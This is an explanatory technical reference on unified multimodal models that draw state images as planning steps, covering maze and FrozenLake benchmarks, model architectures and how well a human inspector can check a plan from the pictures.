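# Generated images as planning steps in unified multimodal models

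## What it means for a model to draw its plan

A unified multimodal model is a single AI model that can both interpret and generate text and images. Unlike a vision-language model, which can answer questions about a photograph only in words, a unified model can also reply with a picture, or write a sentence, draw an image, and then continue writing with that image as context. *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?* (Zhu, Kan and colleagues, 2026) lists BAGEL, Janus-Pro, OmniGen2 and LongCat-Next among recent examples. The survey *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models* (2025) groups such models by how they generate images. Diffusion models remove noise from an image in steps, autoregressive models predict an image piece by piece, much as a language model predicts words, and hybrids combine the two methods.

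Such a model can plan a route by drawing the scene as it would look after each move. A maze task in *UniG2U-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for unified models, is a simple example. The model receives a picture of a maze with a blue dot at the start. It must generate exactly one new picture for each move, in which only the blue dot may move. The rules forbid arrows, annotations and collages. The model then lists the moves.

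A state image is a generated picture of the environment as it would look at one point in a plan. The ordered series of state images, with any text between them, is a drawn trace. In interleaved planning, the model alternates text steps with state images. In image-only planning, the model outputs only images, and a person or a program infers the moves from the differences between them.

The value of drawing a plan is still in dispute. *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) argues that a shared interface for reading and drawing images does not establish that the two abilities help each other. In one design tested there, training on both tasks together improved image reading but worsened drawing; in another, the effect was reversed. Zhu and colleagues gave unified models correct pictures made outside the model and found that these helped on easy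 planning problems, but on harder ones the gains became unstable and often disappeared. They tested the models' own pictures only on the easy problems.

### From written steps to pictures

The idea of drawing a plan grew out of chain of thought, in which a language model writes intermediate steps before its answer. Written steps helped a great deal with arithmetic and logic but less with spatial problems, where the model has to use prose to keep track of where everything is.

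In *Mind's Eye of LLMs*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2024) tried a simple remedy called Visualization-of-Thought, which added one instruction to the prompt: "Visualize the state after each reasoning step." The model, GPT-4, could not generate images, so after each step it printed a small grid of special characters and emoji, with a house for the starting point and an office block for the destination. Across 496 navigation maps, the share of complete routes that reached the destination rose from 9.5% with ordinary chain of thought to 14.7%. When the model only had to name the next step of a route, accuracy rose from 48.6% to 55.3%.

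The gain was real, but the drawings were often wrong. The same team examined the final grid in GPT-4's replies to the navigation task. About 51% of the grids obeyed the rules, for instance by going round obstacles, but only 26% matched the state they were supposed to depict. At least 24% therefore obeyed the rules but showed the wrong state, which makes it hard to check a plan by looking at it. Even a correct grid led to a correct answer only 65% of the time. When the researchers removed the word "reasoning" from the prompt, GPT-4 in one example gave a wrong answer before drawing its grids, so the grids could not have helped produce that answer.

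Text characters can represent a grid of symbols but little else, so some systems called external drawing tools. These tools became unnecessary once models such as Chameleon could generate images themselves. In *Imagine while Reasoning in Space*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a unified model to generate an image after each written step, a method they named Multimodal Visualization-of-Thought. In *Visual Planning*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) then removed the words altogether. Their model was trained only on images and video and handles no text, so it is not strictly a unified multimodal model. They chose it to keep language out of the experiment, and argue that the method carries over to any model that can generate images.

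Models now plan in words much better than older accounts suggest. In *VSP*, a benchmark of spatial planning from pictures (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), the best model tested found a safe path on 68% of 3×3 maps and 23% of 8×8 maps. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 solved 96 of 100 maze images in *From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) without drawing anything. Models in that test typically transcribed the picture into a text grid and then searched the grid in prose, roughly in the manner of breadth-first search (BFS), which tries every cell one move away, then every cell two moves away, and so on. On ten very hard 20×20 mazes, GPT-5.5 solved only four. Still, nobody can now defend drawing by saying that models can't plan small mazes in text. Li and colleagues give a better reason alongside their accuracy figures, which is that pictures offer a more direct way to follow what the model is doing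 than coordinates within text.

### Maze, FrozenLake and MiniBehavior

Most of the experiments use three small grid environments. A program can compute the correct picture after any move there, so every generated picture can be checked against it.

Li and colleagues generated the mazes for the Maze task with the software described in *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets* (2023), which lays out corridors by a randomised search. FrozenLake began as a toy problem for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. The Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake*, the documentation for the current open-source version, sets out its rules. MiniBehavior comes from *Mini-BEHAVIOR* (2023), a benchmark that recasts household chores in a simplified grid world. The planning studies use one of its chores, installing a printer.

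| Environment | What the picture contains | Moves | What the rules forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Walls, a start marker, a goal | Up, down, left, right | Crossing a wall |
| FrozenLake | Ice, holes, an elf, a gift that marks the goal | Up, down, left, right | Stepping into a hole |
| MiniBehavior | A red triangle (the agent), a printer, a brown table | Up, down, left, right, pick up, drop; in some versions also toggle | Walking through the table or a printer still on the floor; picking up a printer that is not in a neighbouring cell; dropping it away from the table |

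Each step covers one cell, and no environment allows diagonal moves. In the original FrozenLake, the ice is slippery by default, and the elf goes in the intended direction only a third of the time. The planning studies leave out slipping because it would give a move several possible results, so there would be no single correct image of the next state.

Studies draw and define these worlds differently, which matters when comparing them. In Li and colleagues' Maze pictures, red arrows accumulate, so the last picture shows the whole path, while their FrozenLake and MiniBehavior pictures show only the current position. Their version of MiniBehavior has seven actions, while Xu and colleagues' version has six because it omits toggling the printer on. In MiniBehavior, the printer disappears from the map once the agent picks it up, and Li and colleagues record in text that the agent is carrying it.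 A single picture can't show this, because their dataset also includes rooms that never had a printer.

*JUICE* (2026) describes a model, trained on 55,939 FrozenLake maps, that draws the entire route on one copy of the map and produces the list of moves along with it.

### A three-by-three lake

One small lake will serve as the example from here on. It has three rows and three columns, numbered from 0, and a position is written as (row, column). The elf starts at (0,0), the top left corner. The gift lies at (2,2), the bottom right corner, and there is one hole, at (1,1), in the middle. In the letters of the FrozenLake software, with S for start, F for frozen, H for hole and G for goal, it looks like this:

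```
S F F
F H F
F F G
```

One solution is Down, Down, Right, Right. A model that draws this plan correctly produces four state images:

1. After Down, the elf stands at (1,0), on the left edge, with the hole immediately to its right.
2. After Down, it stands at (2,0), the bottom left corner.
3. After Right, it stands at (2,1), with the hole directly above it and the gift in the next cell.
4. After Right, it stands at (2,2), on the gift's cell.

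Nothing else changes. The hole stays at (1,1) in all four pictures, the gift stays where it was, and there is never more than one elf.

The route Right, Right, Down, Down is equally short and goes round the other side of the hole. There are 256 possible sequences of four moves, and only these two reach the gift. A fair score has to accept both. Xu and colleagues' exact-match score does, because it measures the share of plans that are legal throughout and as short as possible. Zhu and colleagues criticise earlier tests for comparing each plan with a single reference answer and so rejecting valid alternatives. Training data can have a similar bias. Each map in *JUICE* comes with one target route, and ties are broken by taking the first available direction in the order left, up, down, right. On the example lake, this rule always gives Down, Down, Right, Right.

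Coordinate conventions also differ. Li and colleagues count from 0, as this report does, but put the column first, so they would write the elf's position after the first Down as [0,1] rather than (1,0). Xu and colleagues put the row first and count from 1.

### Predicting an outcome and finding a route

Two quite different tasks go by the names Maze, FrozenLake and MiniBehavior.

In outcome prediction, the task in Multimodal Visualization-of-Thought, the model receives the moves and predicts where they lead. On the example lake, a question might give the moves Down, Right and ask whether the elf reaches the gift, falls into the hole, or stays safe without arriving. The model only needs to follow the moves to find that the elf falls in. In route finding, the model receives only the lake and must produce the moves itself. Visual Planning uses this task and also requires the route to be as short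 as possible.

Predicting where a given sequence of moves ends can be much easier than it looks. In the Maze data of Li and colleagues, no sequence ever runs into a wall, so the end point depends only on the start and the number of moves in each direction. A model could add these up, find the letter at the resulting cell, and answer every question correctly without looking at the walls. Finding a route through the maze allows no such shortcut. The multiple-choice format also makes it easier to score points without solving the task. In the FrozenLake test set, the correct option is A for 735 of 1,664 questions, so a program that always answered A would score 44%. In MiniBehavior it would score 52%. By contrast, randomly guessing a four-move route on the example lake succeeds less than 1% of the time.

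Wu and colleagues tested both tasks on FrozenLake maps in their *VSP* benchmark, with models that answered in text. After training on 10,000 examples of each task, the vision-language model LLaVA correctly judged the consequence of a given series of moves 93% of the time, but found a safe path only 60% of the time. InternLM, another open model, reached 59% and 17% after the same training. The comparison is a little rough, because guessing gives 50% on the judgement task, and because difficulty was graded by path length for judgement and by map size for route finding. The gap also nearly disappeared on a problem about stacking coloured blocks, where the trained LLaVA scored 100% on consequences and 97% on full plans. Still, the maze results show that a model's skill at the first task doesn't guarantee skill at the second. A model that accurately draws moves someone else chose has shown that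 it can track a changing scene, but it may be unable to choose the moves itself.

In outcome prediction, the moves are known in advance, so each state image has exactly one correct version. In route finding, the first picture of the example plan could correctly show the elf at either (1,0) or (0,1). If the model also writes its moves, a reader can check each picture against the move beside it. In image-only planning, the pictures are the only record of the moves, so if the elf is badly drawn, the reader can't be sure which move the model chose.

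### Two questions about the pictures

The first question of this reference is whether a person can inspect a plan through the pictures a model draws. Suppose someone wants to approve the elf's route before the elf sets out. Four pictures of the lake seem ideal for this, because it takes no training to see an elf walk around a hole.

The second is how drawing errors distort what that person sees. On the example lake, if the elf is missing from the third picture, the plan looks broken, though the written moves may still be correct: Down, Down, Right, Right. An error that hides a bad plan is worse. A model might leave the hole out of its first picture and then draw the elf going Down, Right, Down, Right, across the centre. Each picture follows naturally from the one before, so a person who looks only at the pictures would approve a route that ends in the water.

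## How unified models produce pictures, and what an inspector sees of the process

If the hole vanishes from a picture of the lake, the part of the model that works out the plan may have dropped it, or that part may have kept it and the part that generates the picture left it out. Both mistakes produce the same image, so an inspector who sees only the image can't tell which one occurred. Any other evidence the inspector could examine depends on how the model makes pictures and what it carries over from a finished picture into the next step of the plan.

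The designs below all use the transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which in a language model are words or parts of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and updates that list layer by layer with information from other tokens. A unified model has to fit pictures into this process.

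### Image tokens

Chameleon, an early unified model from Meta, handles a picture much like a piece of text:

1. A tokenizer, which is a separate network, replaces each small patch of an image with the closest entry in a codebook, a fixed list of image pieces. *MoMa* (2024), which builds on Chameleon's design, gives the numbers: an image of 512×512 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens, each one of 8,192 possible entries.
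2. A single transformer predicts one token after another. Image tokens and text tokens share a vocabulary of 65,536, so the transformer can pass from a sentence to a picture and back.
3. After the transformer has produced 1,024 image tokens, a detokenizer converts them into an ordinary image file, as *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (2024) describes.

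The tokens form a 32 by 32 grid. If the three-by-three lake fills the image, each cell takes up about 114 tokens. When the elf moves down one cell, only the tokens for two cells need to change, but the model predicts all 1,024 again, including the hundred or so that depict the hole. A plan of four moves takes 4,096 image tokens, compared with perhaps a dozen tokens in words.

Li and colleagues trained Anole, a version of Chameleon tuned to alternate text and images, to draw its plans. For *Visual Planning*, Xu and colleagues used the Large Vision Model, which also predicts image tokens.

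In this design, the model can use the image tokens directly in the next step of the plan, and only people need the rendered picture. A system may still render the picture and tokenize it again between steps, which loses some detail. Li and colleagues prepared their model for this loss by running each training image through the tokenizer and detokenizer a random number of times, from zero to ten.

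Tokens are convenient for an inspector because they are whole numbers. An inspector who saves the 1,024 numbers can later run them through the same detokenizer and get the same picture. With the model's weights, the inspector can also recompute the hidden states for those tokens.

An inspector should save the tokens themselves, not just the prompt and settings, because generating them again from the prompt is less dependable. While training the model described in *LongCat-Next* (2026), the Meituan LongCat Team computed the same token's probability with the software that generates outputs and with the software that trains the model. The results occasionally differed greatly, from above 0.4 in one to about 0.01 in the other. The team attributes this to differences in hardware or numerical precision, and found that one such token could spoil everything generated after it.

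LongCat-Next can also store far more information per image position than Chameleon, the earlier token-based model. Chameleon represents each patch of 16×16 pixels with one token chosen from 8,192 entries, which carries only 13 bits. LongCat-Next uses eight codebooks of 16,384 entries each. Its tokenizer finds the entry in the first codebook closest to the patch's features, subtracts it, finds the closest match for the remainder in the second codebook, and so on through all eight. The sum of the eight entries represents the patch, which allows up to 112 bits per position. The transformer still takes one step per position, and a small additional network works out the eight entries.

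LongCat-Next generates images in two stages. A pixel decoder first produces an image with the right layout and objects but too little detail, and a second network, the refiner, then adds fine texture. The refiner uses a method related to diffusion, which normally starts from random noise, so reproducing an image exactly would require that noise as well as the tokens. *LongCat-Next* states that the current version aims for good-looking images and requires reconstruction only to preserve the meaning. That may be enough for a photograph of a dog, but not for a picture used to plan an elf's route across a lake, where a shift of one cell changes whether the elf survives.

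### Two descriptions of the same token

Even if an inspector has every token, the picture may not reflect how the transformer treats those tokens. Each image token has two embeddings, or lists of numbers. The transformer uses a token embedding to process the token, and the detokenizer uses a visual embedding from the codebook to draw it. According to *Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens* (2024), Chameleon's codebook stores 256 numbers for each entry, while that of LlamaGen, another image generator, stores 8. The codebook and the transformer learn their embeddings in separate rounds of training, and tokens that are similar in one set of embeddings need not be similar in the other.

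Li and colleagues measured how well the two sets of embeddings agree in Chameleon, the Large Vision Model and LlamaGen. For each image token, they listed the most similar tokens under each set and counted how many appeared on both lists. On average, the top-10 lists shared about one token and the top-50 lists shared about ten. This is well above chance, since two random lists of ten from Chameleon's codebook would share about 0.01 tokens, but it is low for two descriptions of the same things. If the transformer confuses two tokens with similar token embeddings, the resulting image patch may look quite different from the intended one.

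To show what this does to a picture, the same researchers swapped the tokens of a FrozenLake image in Anole for their closest neighbours, using token embeddings in one version and visual embeddings in the other. They then tokenized and detokenized the results ten times. The version based on token embeddings had altered colours and distorted symbols, including the elf. Because the swap came first, the test doesn't show how much damage ten rounds would do to an untouched picture. They also noticed small differences from the original after ordinary tokenizing and detokenizing. Their remedy, the token discrepancy loss, adds a training penalty for putting probability on tokens that would look wrong.

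*Latent Sketchpad* (2025) reports a more extreme case with Liquid, another model that predicts image tokens. When the researchers kept Liquid's image embeddings fixed while training it on mazes, it drew chaotic images that nobody could interpret. Letting the embeddings change made the images orderly, although the maze walls still moved.

### A separate diffusion decoder

Many unified models generate images with a diffusion decoder, a separate network that turns random noise into an image. *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement. A language model first produces a fairly small set of vectors that summarise what the picture should contain, and a small connecting network passes them to the decoder as guidance. *G²TR* (2026) describes a recent model, InternVL-U, that adds a diffusion module to an existing vision-language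 model. InternVL-U may not pass information through such a narrow channel.

The arrangement needs relatively little training because both halves are pretrained. Deng and colleagues see the narrow channel between them as its weakness. The language model must compress its input and reasoning into those few vectors, and some information from a long chain of text and images is likely to be lost.

For someone checking a plan, the more worrying problem is detail that the decoder adds. Suppose the vectors describe an elf on the left edge of a lake with one hole, but not where the hole is. The decoder still has to paint the hole somewhere, and if it has learned from many lakes with holes in the middle, it will probably put this one there too. If the hole really is in the middle, the picture will be correct by luck, and the inspector would wrongly conclude that the planning part had kept track of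 it. LongCat-Next's refiner does something similar but milder when it adds texture that the tokens do not contain. Added texture is harmless on a lake, but a diffusion decoder with vague guidance can also fill in the position of an object.

If the system feeds the generated picture back into the model, the position the decoder invented for the hole becomes part of the input for the next move. The inspector then sees the same picture the model uses, and part of the plan has come from the decoder. If the system keeps the guiding vectors and discards the picture, the inspector has seen a detail that later moves don't use.

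A picture and text generated separately can also contradict each other when both are correct. *JUICE* describes a model in which one network works out both the drawn route and the list of moves, and two fixed decoders turn its output into pixels and words. On mazes with several valid solutions, generating the two independently produced a correct, matching pair only 54.6% of the time, often because the model drew one valid route and wrote out another. On the three-by-three lake, for example, the drawing could go down the left side of the hole while the text listed Right, Right, Down, Down. When the model generated both together, so that each could adjust to the other, the figure rose to 93.7%. Generating the picture first gave 95.2%, and generating the text first gave 85.3%.

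### Diffusion inside the shared transformer

Deng and colleagues' model, BAGEL, avoids the narrow channel by running diffusion inside the transformer. It has one set of transformer weights for text and for reading images, and another for generating images. The two sets exchange information over the whole sequence at every layer, so the image-generating weights have access to every earlier word and picture in full, instead of a summary.

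The team tested this choice on a smaller version with 1.5 billion parameters, comparing a single shared set of weights with versions that duplicated part of each layer or all of it. The fully duplicated version learned best, especially at generating images. As a result, BAGEL has 14 billion parameters, but only 7 billion are active at a time.

BAGEL represents each picture in two ways. A variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses and restores images, turns the picture into latents, compact grids of continuous numbers that preserve visual detail. A separate image encoder extracts what the picture shows. To draw, the model starts with noisy latents and removes the noise over many steps. When the picture is finished, BAGEL replaces the noisy latents with clean ones. Every later word or picture can use the clean latents and the encoder's output, but not the noisy intermediate stages.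 *Visual-Aware CoT* (2025), which builds on BAGEL, describes the same cycle, in which the model adds each result to the sequence and continues from there.

This puts an inspector in a fairly good position. The VAE turns the same clean latents into the picture the person sees, and what the model discards while drawing cannot directly influence a later move. But compressing the image file again gives latents that are close to the originals, not identical, so a careful log should keep the latents themselves. The model also doesn't necessarily use everything it keeps. During training, the team randomly removed the clean latents of earlier pictures 10% of the time and the encoder's description 50% of the time, so BAGEL has learned to draw without either.

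*The Elephant in the Question* (Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro, 2026) groups SenseNova-U1 with BAGEL because both have separate weights for drawing. Show-o2 and HunyuanImage-3.0 use one set of weights for text and images. Liquid and Janus-Pro predict image tokens one by one, as Chameleon does.

### Sketches of internal states

*Latent Sketchpad* gives visual steps to two vision-language models that can't draw, Gemma3 and Qwen2.5-VL, by adding a module called the vision head. At set points in the written plan, the vision head produces a series of visual latents. In this paper, these are vectors like those the model's image encoder would compute from a real picture. The latents go back into the sequence, and the model continues writing.

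None of this requires a picture. A second network, the sketch decoder, translates the latents into an image so that people can see them. The researchers trained it separately on 50 million doodles from the drawing game *Quick, Draw!*, then tested it on mazes, which it had never seen. It reproduced the mazes' structure well, but arrows and digits were less clear. A wobbly arrow in a sketch may therefore be an error by the decoder rather than a flaw in the latents.

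A sketch can also be correct when the written plan is wrong. On 500 test mazes, Qwen2.5-VL with the vision head drew a valid path from start to goal in 66.6% of cases, but wrote a fully correct list of moves in only 53.0%. So in at least 68 mazes, the sketch showed a valid route but the written moves were wrong, and a person who judged those plans by their sketches would have wrongly approved them. The gap was smaller for Gemma3, at 75.6% and 72.2%. It almost disappeared for Qwen2.5-VL after the researchers trained the connection between its image encoder and its language model for longer, with 82.6% valid sketches and 82.0% correct lists.

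The researchers also connected the system to GPT-4o, which can't take in another model's latents and so receives the rendered sketch instead. The person and the model therefore see the same image. The success rate rose from 8.6% to 12.4%, but this is hard to interpret because the system supplied a new sketch only when all of GPT-4o's moves up to that point were correct. Receiving a sketch therefore indicated that those moves were correct, whatever the sketch showed.

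Other planners never render their visual states as images. In *Machine Mental Imagery*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to put hidden states back into its sequence as visual tokens, so an inspector has no picture to look at.

### Writing inside the picture

*UniCanvas* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and puts everything in the picture, including the words. Its diffusion model has no text output. For each step of a plan, the model first writes on the current image, for example the name of the next move. It then turns the annotated image into the scene as it would look after that move, and the next step starts from this new scene.

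Writing legible words was the difficult part. Existing open image-editing models could not do it, even on a blank image. The researchers therefore first trained the model to answer questions about pictures by writing the answers on them. In later training, they also rewarded it when CLIP, a model that compares images with text, matched an annotated picture to the right words.

UniCanvas passes only the image from one step to the next, so in principle an inspector can see everything that carries over. The image is a less exact record than a token log, because a badly drawn word might be read as either of two moves, and small variations in the pixels could carry information that a person wouldn't notice. The system plans reasonably well. After training on 4,000 examples, it solved 77% of FrozenLake maps between 3×3 and 6×6, compared with 72% for Qwen2.5-VL, trained to answer in text, and 24%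 for BAGEL, trained to alternate text and pictures.

The table compares what the model and the person receive in each system and what someone would have to save to reproduce both.

| System | What enters the next step | What the person sees | What to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon, Anole | Image tokens | The detokenizer's painting of those tokens | The tokens |
| LongCat-Next | Tokens from eight codebooks | A painting of the tokens with added texture | The tokens and the refiner's starting noise |
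| BAGEL | Clean latents and the encoder's description | The picture restored from the same latents | The latents |
| Latent Sketchpad with Gemma3 or Qwen2.5-VL | Visual latents | A separate decoder's sketch of them | The latents and the sketch |
| Latent Sketchpad with GPT-4o | The rendered sketch | The same sketch | The image file |
| UniCanvas | The image, with no separate text | The same image, restored from its latents | The latents |

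### Picturing hidden states with V-LENS

In all these systems, the transformer computes much that never appears in its images or text. Braun and colleagues developed V-LENS, a tool that uses the model's own image generator to make some of this computation visible. Their standard example is the question "On which continent does the biggest land animal live?" A model can answer "Africa" without writing "elephant", though it presumably has to identify the elephant to reach that answer.

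V-LENS takes the hidden state of one token, such as "animal", from a chosen layer. It then gives the model the short drawing request "a photo of a thing" and replaces the hidden state of "thing" with the one it took. If the model draws an elephant, the hidden state of "animal" carried information about elephants.

Hidden states in different layers have different averages and spreads, so V-LENS has to adjust the state before inserting it:

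```
v = μ_R + s_R · Dx / ‖Dx‖     with  x = h − μ_ℓ  and  D = diag(σ_R / σ_ℓ)
```

Here h is the hidden state from layer ℓ, and R is the layer where V-LENS inserts it. Subtracting the average state μ_ℓ leaves what is particular to this token. D rescales each number from the typical spread in layer ℓ to the typical spread in layer R. V-LENS then scales the result to s_R, the usual distance from the average in layer R, and adds that average, μ_R. The method needs only these statistics from ordinary text and no additional training. This helps an inspector because a decoder trained for the purpose might learn to add the elephant itself.

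The researchers tested whether the pictures depend on context or only on the word itself. In one test, a sentence used the same word in two senses, such as a whiskered seal and a red wax seal. BAGEL drew both meanings correctly for 12.5 of 20 words, averaged over two orders of the sentence, and Show-o2, SenseNova-U1 and HunyuanImage-3.0 did so for 15 each. Another test was harder because the text only described the object. For "trunk", for example, the model had to draw an elephant after one description and a tree after another. Show-o2 got both right in 8 of 30 pairs and BAGEL in 2.

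How often V-LENS recovers an unnamed intermediate object depends heavily on the questions and also on the layer. With one set of 16 questions, it recovered the right object for at least two thirds of the correctly answered ones in each of five models. On a larger set of new questions, the average over three models was 33%. Just before Show-o2's answer, the object appeared for 11 of 15 questions at layer 24 and for none at layer 27. V-LENS still sometimes succeeds where tools that translate hidden states into words fail. At the last word of the description, those tools ranked the object among their top ten words for at most four questions per model.

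The same technique can also be used to train a model. In sentences such as "A candle and a sandwich were on the table. He ate it," the hidden state of "it" rarely produced a picture of a sandwich before training, even when the model could say what "it" was. Braun and colleagues trained three models to produce the right picture from that state. The share of sentence pairs with both pictures correct rose from 2% to 86% in BAGEL, from 11% to 94% in SenseNova-U1 and from 6% to 86% in HunyuanImage-3.0.

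In a further experiment, Show-o2 and HunyuanImage-3.0 were trained on pictures of how objects end up, such as white bread that has been in a toaster. Show-o2's share of correct text answers about the training stories rose from 36% to 50%, and training on the wrong pictures gave no such gain. HunyuanImage-3.0's share rose from 40% to 51% with the right pictures, but it also rose to 48% with the wrong ones, so most of that gain had little to do with what the pictures showed.

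V-LENS could help with the missing hole, since it examines the transformer's hidden states instead of the finished state image. However, tests so far have used recognisable things such as elephants and bread, while a planner has to represent which cell each thing is in. Braun and colleagues also point out that a hidden state may contain information that the lens does not bring out, so if V-LENS drew only ice from the state behind the word "Right", the model might still represent the hole in the correct cell.

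## Choosing how much of the plan to draw

An inspector who can't look inside the transformer has to rely on the pictures, and the designer of a planner decides how many there will be. The model can draw one picture for each move, a few key states, a single picture with the whole route on it, or a continuous video. For the plan Down, Down, Right, Right on the three-by-three lake, the choices look like this:

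| Format | What the model draws | What the inspector doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| One picture per move | The elf at (1,0), (2,0), (2,1) and (2,2) | Routes the model considered and dropped |
| Key states | The elf in the bottom left corner, then on the gift | The elf at (1,0) and (2,1) |
| Whole route | One lake, with a line down the left edge and along the bottom | The lake as it looks after each move |
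| Video | 81 frames in a typical clip, about 20 for each move | Routes the model considered and dropped |

### Costs and omissions

Chameleon would need 4,096 image tokens to draw every move of this plan, but only 2,048 for two key states and 1,024 for a single picture of the route. *DeltaV* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that another token-based model needs 576 tokens for a picture of 384×384 pixels. A typical step of written reasoning takes 50 to 100. The paper argues that this imbalance also harms training, because most of the training goes into learning to redraw things that have not changed.

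Their own model, DeltaV, draws only the changes. It represents the first picture in full, then adds a small set of update tokens at each step, using fewer when the new picture closely resembles earlier ones. Compared with drawing full images, this cut the number of newly generated visual tokens by 55.6% on average and improved reasoning scores by 3.3%. It might also help someone inspecting the images, since a hole that stays in place doesn't have to be redrawn. One worry is that the number of tokens depends on visual similarity, so the step that takes the elf into the water could get few tokens because it changes very little of the picture.

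Drawing only key states is a simpler way to reduce computation, but the designer has to choose those states well. If the pictures show the elf at each corner of its route, the inspector can fill in the straight stretches. If the only picture shows the elf standing on the gift, the inspector can't tell which of the two safe routes the elf took, or whether it walked straight through the hole.

One image can show the whole plan when the plan is a route. The model in *DiffThinker* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) draws a red line across the map, and a program converts the line into moves. This works on FrozenLake because only the elf's position changes. In MiniBehavior, the agent picks up a printer, and one picture can't show the room both before and after. *MMGR* (2025), a benchmark for image and video models, has a maze measure that needs a frame-by-frame record, so image models get no score on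 it. *ViGoR-Bench* (2026) has separate instructions for judging the process in mazes. They tell the judge to score only the model's frames and to use the correct final maze just for comparison.

A finished route also doesn't show the order in which the model worked it out. A line from the elf to the gift looks as though someone drew it from one end to the other. He et al. looked at DiffThinker's unfinished images and found several candidate paths at once, which the model gradually reduced to one. On the lake, this could mean faint lines on both sides of the hole, one of which fades and leaves no trace in the finished image the inspector sees.

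### One set of tasks for three kinds of model

Most studies test a single format, so differences between their results could come from the tasks. *VBVR-Pro* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from that of *Visual Planning*) allows a closer comparison with a suite of 300 tasks. Each task has a program that generates problems, solves them, and renders every solution both as a video and as one or more images. For interleaved models, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote short reasoning text to precede each image. Gemini was given the full solution, so the text explains a known answer and contains no real search.

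The number of images depends on the task:

- In 209 tasks, the model draws only the final state, such as a completed Sudoku grid.
- In 58 tasks, it draws key states, such as the board after each move of a sliding-block puzzle.
- In 33 tasks, it draws states at regular intervals through a continuous process, such as rotating an object.

Mazes are an exception in VBVR-Pro because the whole route appears in one picture, so the paper does not directly test drawing the route one move at a time.

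The team trained nine open models on 250 of the tasks, with 5,000 problems per task. They then tested the models on new problems from 50 of those tasks and on 50 tasks left out of training. Programs scored every output from 0 to 1. The table shows the best trained model of each kind.

| Model | Output | Parameters | Overall | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 | Single image | 32 billion | 0.407 | 0.484 | 0.330 |
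| SenseNova-U1 | Text and images | 16 billion, 8 billion active | 0.638 | 0.811 | 0.464 |
| Wan2.2-I2V-A14B | Video | 27 billion, 14 billion active | 0.670 | 0.808 | 0.532 |

On familiar tasks, a few pictures did as well as a whole video, and the team notes that they are much more efficient to generate. Video did better on unfamiliar tasks. It also did better on familiar tasks that involve moving or rotating things, where Wan2.2 scored 0.898 and SenseNova-U1 scored 0.764.

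These results can't all be attributed to the format, because the three models also differ in size and architecture, and the team retrained all of SenseNova-U1's weights but only small added modules in the other two. Closed models make the format's effect even harder to isolate. Seedream 5.0 Pro, which also produces single images, scored 0.629 on the 50 unfamiliar tasks without any of this training, well above the best trained video model.

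BAGEL and ThinkMorph are the closest to a matched pair, because ThinkMorph is an interleaved model made by training BAGEL further on text and images. After training on VBVR-Pro, BAGEL scored 0.172 with single images and ThinkMorph scored 0.373. ThinkMorph still scored 0.349 when trained with only one image per problem, so the number of images explains little of the gap.

That last figure comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient at a time. It gives better evidence than the comparison between models because the model stays the same:

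| Training material | SenseNova-U1 | ThinkMorph |
|---|---|---|
| Full text, several images | 0.638 | 0.373 |
| Full text, one image | 0.527 | 0.349 |
| Placeholder text, several images | 0.629 | 0.374 |

Cutting the images to one lowered SenseNova-U1's score by 0.111 points, while replacing the text with meaningless placeholders lowered it by only 0.009. *VBVR-Pro* concludes that visual steps matter more than written ones on these tasks. Most of the 300 tasks have only one output image to begin with, so the drop may be larger on tasks that need several.

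The results for route planning are less encouraging, though. On unfamiliar spatial tasks, the category that includes navigation, SenseNova-U1 scored 0.558 with the full material, 0.578 with one image and 0.468 with placeholder text. ThinkMorph followed the same pattern, with 0.535, 0.538 and 0.479. The text seems to have helped, but the extra images did not. This evidence is weak because the paper's tables disagree about some of the other category scores for these models. The ablation also concerns what helps during training. The team tested separately whether a trained model uses its images, by removing or damaging them.

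### Drawing the route in one edit

*Probing Visual Planning in Image Editing Models* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats planning as a single image edit. The model receives a maze and returns the same maze with the solution drawn on it. The paper calls this Editing as Reasoning (EAR) and tests it on a puzzle set named AMAZE, which contains 2,800 test mazes and 350 puzzles about placing queens on a board. The mazes range from 3×3 to 16×16 and are built from squares, triangles, hexagons or rings. A maze counts as solved only if the drawn route matches the reference solution cell for cell.

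Without special training, the models did badly. GPT-Image-1 had the best first-attempt result on the mazes, at 5.4%, and BAGEL solved none. The models failed in different ways. Nano Banana Pro tended to draw lines through most of the maze, which covered 64% of the correct route but also a lot outside it. Seedream 4.5 broke fewer rules, mainly because it rarely finished a path.

The team then trained some of the open models on 3×3 mazes, the smallest size, with 800 examples of each shape. BAGEL's first-attempt score across all sizes rose from 0 to 11.5%, and Qwen-Image-Edit's rose from 1.4% to 35.8%. Janus-Pro, which predicts image tokens one by one, reached only 1.4%. The researchers suspect that diffusion suits the task better because it refines the whole picture at once, but they say the models' earlier training could also explain the difference.

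BAGEL solved mazes larger than any it had trained on, but its success fell to nearly zero on the hardest ones, even after training on 8×8 mazes. The abstract of an earlier conference version calls the generalisation from 3×3 to 16×16 mazes remarkable, which is generous given these results. The model often drew perfect stretches near the start and the goal but failed to join them in the middle. This failure is fairly harmless for someone inspecting the plan, because a gap in a line is easy to see.

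Results on other mazes are stronger. Zhou and colleagues trained BAGEL on 4×4 to 6×6 mazes from an outside benchmark, VFScale, and it then solved 92.5% of the 10×10 mazes and 36.2% of the 15×15 ones. DiffThinker, which builds on Qwen-Image-Edit, solved 97% of 16×16 mazes and 56% of 32×32 mazes after training on its own maze data. A vision-language model with 32 billion parameters, trained on the same data to answer in text, solved 57% of the 16×16 mazes and 3% of the 32×32 ones.

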